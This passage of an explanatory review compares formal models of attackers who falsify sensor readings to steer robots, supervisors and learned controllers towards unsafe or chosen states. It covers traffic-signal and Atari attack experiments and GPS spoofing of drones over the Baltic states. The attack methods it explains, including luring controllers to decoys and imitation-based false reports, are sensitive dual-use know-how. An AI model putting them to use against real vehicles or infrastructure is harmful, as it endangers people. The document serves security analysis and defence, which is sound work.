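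A more capable attacker can be either easier or harder to analyse. An attacker that sees only the true readings, but remembers them all and can choose a new falsification at each step, can do at least as well as any fixed table. With the controller from the construction above, however, finding this attacker's best chance of success means solving a general POMDP. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* cites proofs that no algorithm can compute this chance, or even approximate it, in every case. An attacker that can also see the state is more capable still, but its best attack again takes only polynomial time to compute.

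### Any failure or one chosen place

The choice of target affects what counts as success. In the example with L and R, suppose another attacker succeeds if the robot reaches either the ditch or the decoy. If this attacker turns green into red, the robot reaches the decoy from L and the ditch from R, so the attack succeeds with probability 1. For an attacker who needs the robot at the decoy, the same attack succeeds with probability only 1/2, because reaching the ditch doesn't count.

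A safety analysis can bound the probability that a decoy attack succeeds if the decoy is itself a forbidden state, because adding states to a target set never lowers the probability of reaching it. If an attacker can drive a system into the set of forbidden states with probability at most 0.02, it can't drive the system to one particular forbidden state with a higher probability. This bound doesn't apply if the decoy is a place the system may normally visit, such as a loading bay. An attack that lures a robot to the loading bay might succeed with probability 1 even though the robot never enters a forbidden state.

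The success rate for decoys of this kind also has to be compared with normal operation, because the system may reach them without an attack. In the 2019 model, the supervisor keeps the probability of an unsafe state at 0 when reports are true, so the attack accounts for the whole winning level. But if a robot visits the loading bay in 60% of normal runs and 65% of runs under attack, the attack accounts for only five percentage points.

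Better sensors can help an attacker who wants to send the robot to one particular place. If L and R produced different readings, a fixed table could turn the reading at L into red and the one at R into blue, and the robot would always reach the decoy. But the attacker would then need two replacements. With a budget of one, the robot would reach the decoy with probability 1/2, as before, while the chance of causing any failure would fall from 1 to 1/2.

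### Differences in the rules of the attack

The remaining differences come from modelling choices about the attacker and the victim. In the 2019 model, the attacker can erase a report or forge several in a row, so the supervisor may receive more or fewer reports than there were events. The decoy attacker replaces each reading with exactly one other. If it could also erase readings, a controller that acts at every step would need a rule for what to do when a reading is missing.

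Neither kind of falsification includes the other. The 2019 attacker can forge only compromised events, but a table can replace a reading with one from a sensor the attacker hasn't touched. The most effective single change on the five-by-five grid is to replace o1 with o3, which affects only what the robot receives near sensor 1. In the 2019 model, an attacker could do this only after compromising both events.

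The victim's response matters more when the attacker wants to reach one particular place than when any unsafe state will do. Against a robot, the decoy attacker's false reading selects a command, although the robot may slip while carrying it out. A supervisor only permits events, and chance selects among them. Suppose a plant has three possible moves, each with probability 1/3, and one of them leads to the decoy. If a false report makes the supervisor forbid the other two, the move to the decoy becomes certain. If every supervisor state that permits this move also permits another of the three, the probability of moving to the decoy is at most 1/2. An attacker who wanted any failure could still succeed with probability 1 if both permitted moves led to a failure.

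The attackers also face different limits. The 2019 model requires consistency, while the decoy model sets a budget and requires the starting reading to be true. Within those limits, the decoy attacker can produce sequences of readings that could never occur in normal operation, because the controller has an action for every combination of reading and memory node. Neither model requires the victim to believe that all is well when it reaches the unsafe state or decoy.

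Modellers can combine these rules with either target. For example, *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* combines a chosen target state with an online attacker. The last column of the table shows which differences follow from the choice of target.

| | Meira-Góes and colleagues, 2019 | Rahmani and colleagues, 2025 | Due to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
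| Goal | any unsafe state | a chosen decoy state | yes |
| A crash outside the decoy | success | failure | yes |
| What the attacker can respond to during the run | the current states of the plant and supervisor | only the reading, always in the same way | no |
| Falsification | erase or forge compromised events | replace one reading with another | no |
| Victim | a supervisor that permits events | a controller that issues commands | no |
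| Limits on the attacker | consistency | a budget and a true reading at the start | no |
| Finding the best attack | polynomial time | NP-hard, even without a budget | no |

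## How well do these models describe real vehicles and learned controllers?

The attacks computed so far rest on three main assumptions: the machine has finitely many states with known probabilities, the attacker knows the controller, and an online attacker also follows the machine's true state during the run. The two assumptions about the attacker can only make the computed risk too high, while the one about the machine can make it too high or too low.

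Meira-Góes and colleagues defend their well-informed attacker as a worst case, and researchers who design defences still assume such an attacker. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, study machines that combine several sensors to estimate their position. Their "omniscient" attacker has perfect knowledge of the machine's dynamics, its controller and the alarm threshold. The defender adds small extra commands and checks whether the sensor readings change as expected. In the paper's equations, the attacker's predictions leave out these commands, so the defence depends on even this attacker not knowing them. The paper tests the defence only on a simulated drone.

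The worst-case argument doesn't help if the model of the machine is wrong. In the decoy model of Rahmani and colleagues, for example, a robot that moved as commanded with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8 would follow one four-move path into the hazard with probability 0.66 instead of 0.41. More generally, if a model misplaces 1% of the probability at each move, its estimate of the probability of success within 20 moves can be wrong by up to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percentage points.

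A real vehicle also has no natural list of states. In *A Stochastic Approach for Attack Resilient UAV Motion Planning* (2016), Bezzo, Weimer and colleagues divide a drone's flight area into cells and use an MDP to plan a route that an attacker can't easily turn towards a bad cell. Each cell has to be larger than the biggest position error that measurement noise can cause. Smaller cells describe the drone's position more precisely but make planning slower. The model treats all positions within a cell alike, although a gust is more likely to push the drone into the next cell when the drone is near the edge.

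The planner assumes that at least one sensor is uncompromised, without identifying which one. When the sensors disagree, it gives more weight to positions reported by more of them, on the grounds that attacking several sensors is harder than attacking one. If the attacker has compromised most of the sensors, the planner therefore gives the most weight to a false position. It can guarantee avoiding a bad cell on the next move only if some action has no chance of leading to one from any reported position.

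### When an attempt to deceive the machine may fail

In the grid models, a false reading always has its intended effect. A neural network that interprets camera images is less predictable and has far too many possible inputs to list in a table. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preprint from November 2026, avoids this problem by modelling only the decisions that such networks lead to.

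The machine has a small set of states, and in each state its machine-learning components determine the next action. The attacker picks the action a that it wants the machine to take in state s, and succeeds with a known probability α(s, a). If the attempt fails, the machine behaves as it would have done anyway. The probability of moving to state s′ is therefore

$$\tilde T(s' \mid s, a) = \alpha(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ leads to } s'] + \big(1 - \alpha(s,a)\big)\,P(s' \mid s),$$

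where the term in square brackets counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and P(s′ | s) is the probability of the move without an attack. Suppose an attempt to make a car slow down works with probability 0.3, and the car would have slowed down by itself with probability 0.1. The car then slows down with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

These probabilities define an MDP, and solving it gives the best action to attempt in each state. The paper's example is a self-driving car with six states, such as "lane keeping", "decelerating" and "parking", and an attacker who wants it to stop. From lane keeping, the car can reach a stop through either decelerating or parking. The attacker's best choice depends on how easily it could force a stop from each of those two states, even if the components involved are not used in lane keeping. According to the printed text, the attacker prefers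 the route on which a stop is harder to force, but the equation implies the opposite.

The method also favours fast attacks over more reliable ones. The attacker earns a reward of 1 for every step the car spends in the target state, and later rewards count for less. Suppose each step reduces a reward by 10% and the car stays stopped once it has stopped. Leaving out a factor common to all such attacks, one that works with probability 0.6 after two steps scores 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49, while one that works with probability 0.9 after ten steps scores 0.31. A defender who wants to know the highest probability of ever reaching the target would have to solve the MDP with a different objective.

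The paper is described as work in progress and covers only one system, the car, in three configurations. It reports no measured success rates and does not compare its attack policies with a baseline. The user has to supply every α, and the attacker knows all of these values and the entire state machine. The paper acknowledges that a failed attempt might cause a third action, neither the intended one nor the normal one, and that the chance of success may depend on the image the camera receives.

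### Attackers with less knowledge

Experiments on traffic lights show how much an attacker's knowledge matters in practice. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulates a junction in Cologne. Its controller learned when to change the lights through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. It relies on reports of queues and waiting times. The attacker can only add fake vehicles to the reported queues on one of the four approaches.

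One version of the attacker sees only its own approach and the state of the lights. It trains an imitation of the controller and uses it to choose its false reports. The imitation predicts the real controller's decisions correctly 79% of the time, or 99% with a view of all four approaches. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds.

| Attacker | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
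|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Adds a random number | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Uses an imitation, sees one approach | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Uses an imitation, sees all approaches | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Knows nothing, always adds the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |

In a separate comparison with up to ten false vehicles per lane, full access to the controller's internal parameters raises the average wait only from 16.4 to 17.0 seconds. An attacker who could also change the other reports, in either direction, would raise it to 56.4 seconds. The harm therefore depends much more on which reports the attacker can falsify than on what the attacker knows. Under every attack in the table, the learned controller still gives a shorter average wait than the 38.9 seconds of a fixed timetable.

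This attacker can manage without knowledge because a longer reported queue nearly always works in its favour. An attacker who wants to lead a robot to a decoy has no such simple rule. Places L and R both give a green reading, but the falsification that works at one sends the robot into a ditch at the other. The traffic results therefore don't show that an attacker without knowledge could lead a machine to a chosen state.

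*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second traffic study, compares random noise with two attacks that query the controller. One attack looks for false readings that change the controller's decision as much as possible, and the other looks for readings that lower its estimate of future rewards. The detailed results for Jinan and Hangzhou cover three simulated traffic datasets, two learned controllers and two strengths of attack. Uniform random noise causes the longest average travel time in 10 of these 12 combinations, although some differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

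But the random noise stays within the same limits as the other attacks, so an attacker who found the best false readings would do at least as much harm as the noise does. The two attacks that query the controller choose each reading separately instead of planning a sequence, and they are evidently far from the worst case. Tests of this kind give a lower bound on the damage a learned controller might suffer. The linear programme for the grid robot's arena gives the exact maximum, but only for its small model.

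Li and colleagues also work with real roadside equipment. They disable half of the twelve detector channels in a recording from a real junction, and they run their system for nine hours with physical sensors and a commercial signal controller. These tests measure how well the system handles missing data and how quickly it responds, but the attacks take place only in simulation.

An attacker who knows little about the controller may still know the machine's current situation. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker never queries the victim controller or sees its parameters. It has only recordings of the task being done safely, perhaps by a different controller. But at each step it reads the victim's current observation before deciding how to alter it.

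### Luring a learned controller to a chosen state

The closest experimental counterpart to a decoy attack is the "enchanting attack" in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which targets programs that play Atari games from the images on the screen. A video-prediction model forecasts what the screen would show after different moves, and a planner uses the forecasts to choose moves that lead to the attacker's target state. The attacker then alters the images to make the program choose those moves. In three of the five games, this brought the program to the target state within 40 steps more than 70% of the time.

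These are measured success rates, unlike the decoy probabilities of Rahmani and colleagues. But nobody had computed the best possible attack's success rate, so we can't tell whether 70% is close to the maximum. Researchers can also rerun a game under the same rules as often as they like, which they can't do with a vehicle in traffic.

Later work has mostly studied attacks with other goals. *RAT* (2024) criticises earlier targeted attacks for focusing on a predetermined state or policy, and instead steers the victim towards behaviour that people have marked as desirable for the attacker. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard model, in which the attacker sees the true state at every step and tries to minimise the victim's total reward. This objective doesn't distinguish between a crash, a delay and aimless wandering, any of which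 may result in a low reward.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) has a similar structure to the self-driving car model. The attacker solves an MDP to choose which agent in a team of learned agents to deceive and which action to induce. It then searches for a small change to that agent's observation that produces the action. Such a change may not exist, which is the kind of failure that α represents in the car model. The attacker again aims to make the team perform poorly rather than to reach a particular end state.

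*SEBA* (2025), which attacks controllers that act on camera images, includes a targeted test in which an attempt succeeds if one component of the victim's action, such as the force on a particular joint, falls within a chosen range. On every task, *SEBA* succeeds more often than the two attacks it is compared with, but the test doesn't measure whether an attacker can control where the machine ends up.

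An attack's success rate per action can differ greatly from its probability of reaching the target state. Suppose an attacker can induce the action it wants with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of the other steps, and reaching the target takes 40 such actions. If a single failure ruins the attack, it succeeds with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. But if the victim can always return to the path toward the target after a failure, the attack may succeed almost every time. Converting the success rate per action into a probability of reaching the target requires a model of how the machine moves, like the one in the self-driving car example.

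### Diverted drones and a yacht

Interference with satellite navigation already diverts real vehicles. Jamming drowns out the genuine signals, so the receiver can't determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the receiver calculates a wrong position. Unlike jamming, spoofing could in principle let an attacker lead a vehicle to a chosen place.

In May 2026, several drones that Ukraine had apparently launched at targets in Russia strayed into the Baltic states. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that one hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May and exploded. On 19 May, a NATO fighter jet shot down another over Estonia. The next day, a drone alert in Vilnius, Lithuania, sent people into shelters and closed the airport.

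The drone in the Estonian case seems to have lost its way. Estonia's defence minister said that it was "most likely" Ukrainian, that jamming had diverted it, and that nobody had aimed it at Estonia (WTOP, *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone*, 2026). It remains unproven whether false positions also affected its course.

Ukraine's foreign minister says that Ukrainian investigations have proved that Russia deliberately diverted the drones in Latvia from their targets. Lithuania also accuses Russia of steering drones into NATO airspace by spoofing. Russia denies steering them and presents the incursions as evidence that the Baltic states support Ukrainian attacks. Even if Ukraine is right, an attacker who wants to divert a drone from its target succeeds wherever else the drone goes. The public accounts contain no evidence that anyone had chosen the oil depot or Vilnius as a destination.

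ERR's *The Telegraph*, the Estonian public broadcaster's summary of an article in the British newspaper of that name, reports that false positions made Ukrainian drones turn west towards NATO airspace. If so, the attacker controlled the drones' direction of flight rather than just getting them lost, but may not have controlled their destination.

Geography makes the evidence harder to interpret. Defense News notes that the drones' routes to oil terminals near St Petersburg run close to the Baltic coast, where a drone that loses its true position can drift into allied airspace. Some jammed drones would cross the border even if no attacker was steering them. To show that an attacker had led a drone to a particular place, investigators would need its planned route, the false positions it received and its actual track. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported on 4 November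 that jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, were still affecting the flight paths of Ukrainian drones.

Bezzo and colleagues cite an older demonstration in which false GPS signals took a yacht off its route. It shows that a real vessel can follow false positions, but they describe it in only one line and don't say whether the yacht went to a place chosen in advance.

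### Computed and measured probabilities

We can't use these incidents to calculate a success rate for such attacks and compare it with a model's prediction. News reports cover the drones that crossed a border or caused damage, but not those that met the same interference and stayed on course.

Detector designers face a similar lack of data. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, point out that designers can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate from normal operation, but the rate at which it misses attacks is harder to estimate because representative attack data are scarce. They therefore treat the miss rate as unknown and start from a range of plausible values.

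None of the three papers (the 2019 paper by Meira-Góes and colleagues, the decoy paper by Rahmani and colleagues, and the self-driving car paper) compares a computed attack probability with one measured on a physical machine. A laboratory robot on a five-by-five grid would be enough for a first comparison. A single false entry in the table raises the computed probability of reaching the hazard from 0.085 to 0.720. In 100 runs, the robot's actual probability could usually be measured to within about nine percentage points, which is accurate enough to confirm or refute that rise. A third false entry raises the computed probability only from 0.861 to 0.862. Checking this would take about a million runs with each table, and a tiny error in the assumed chance of slipping would affect the probability more than the third entry does.
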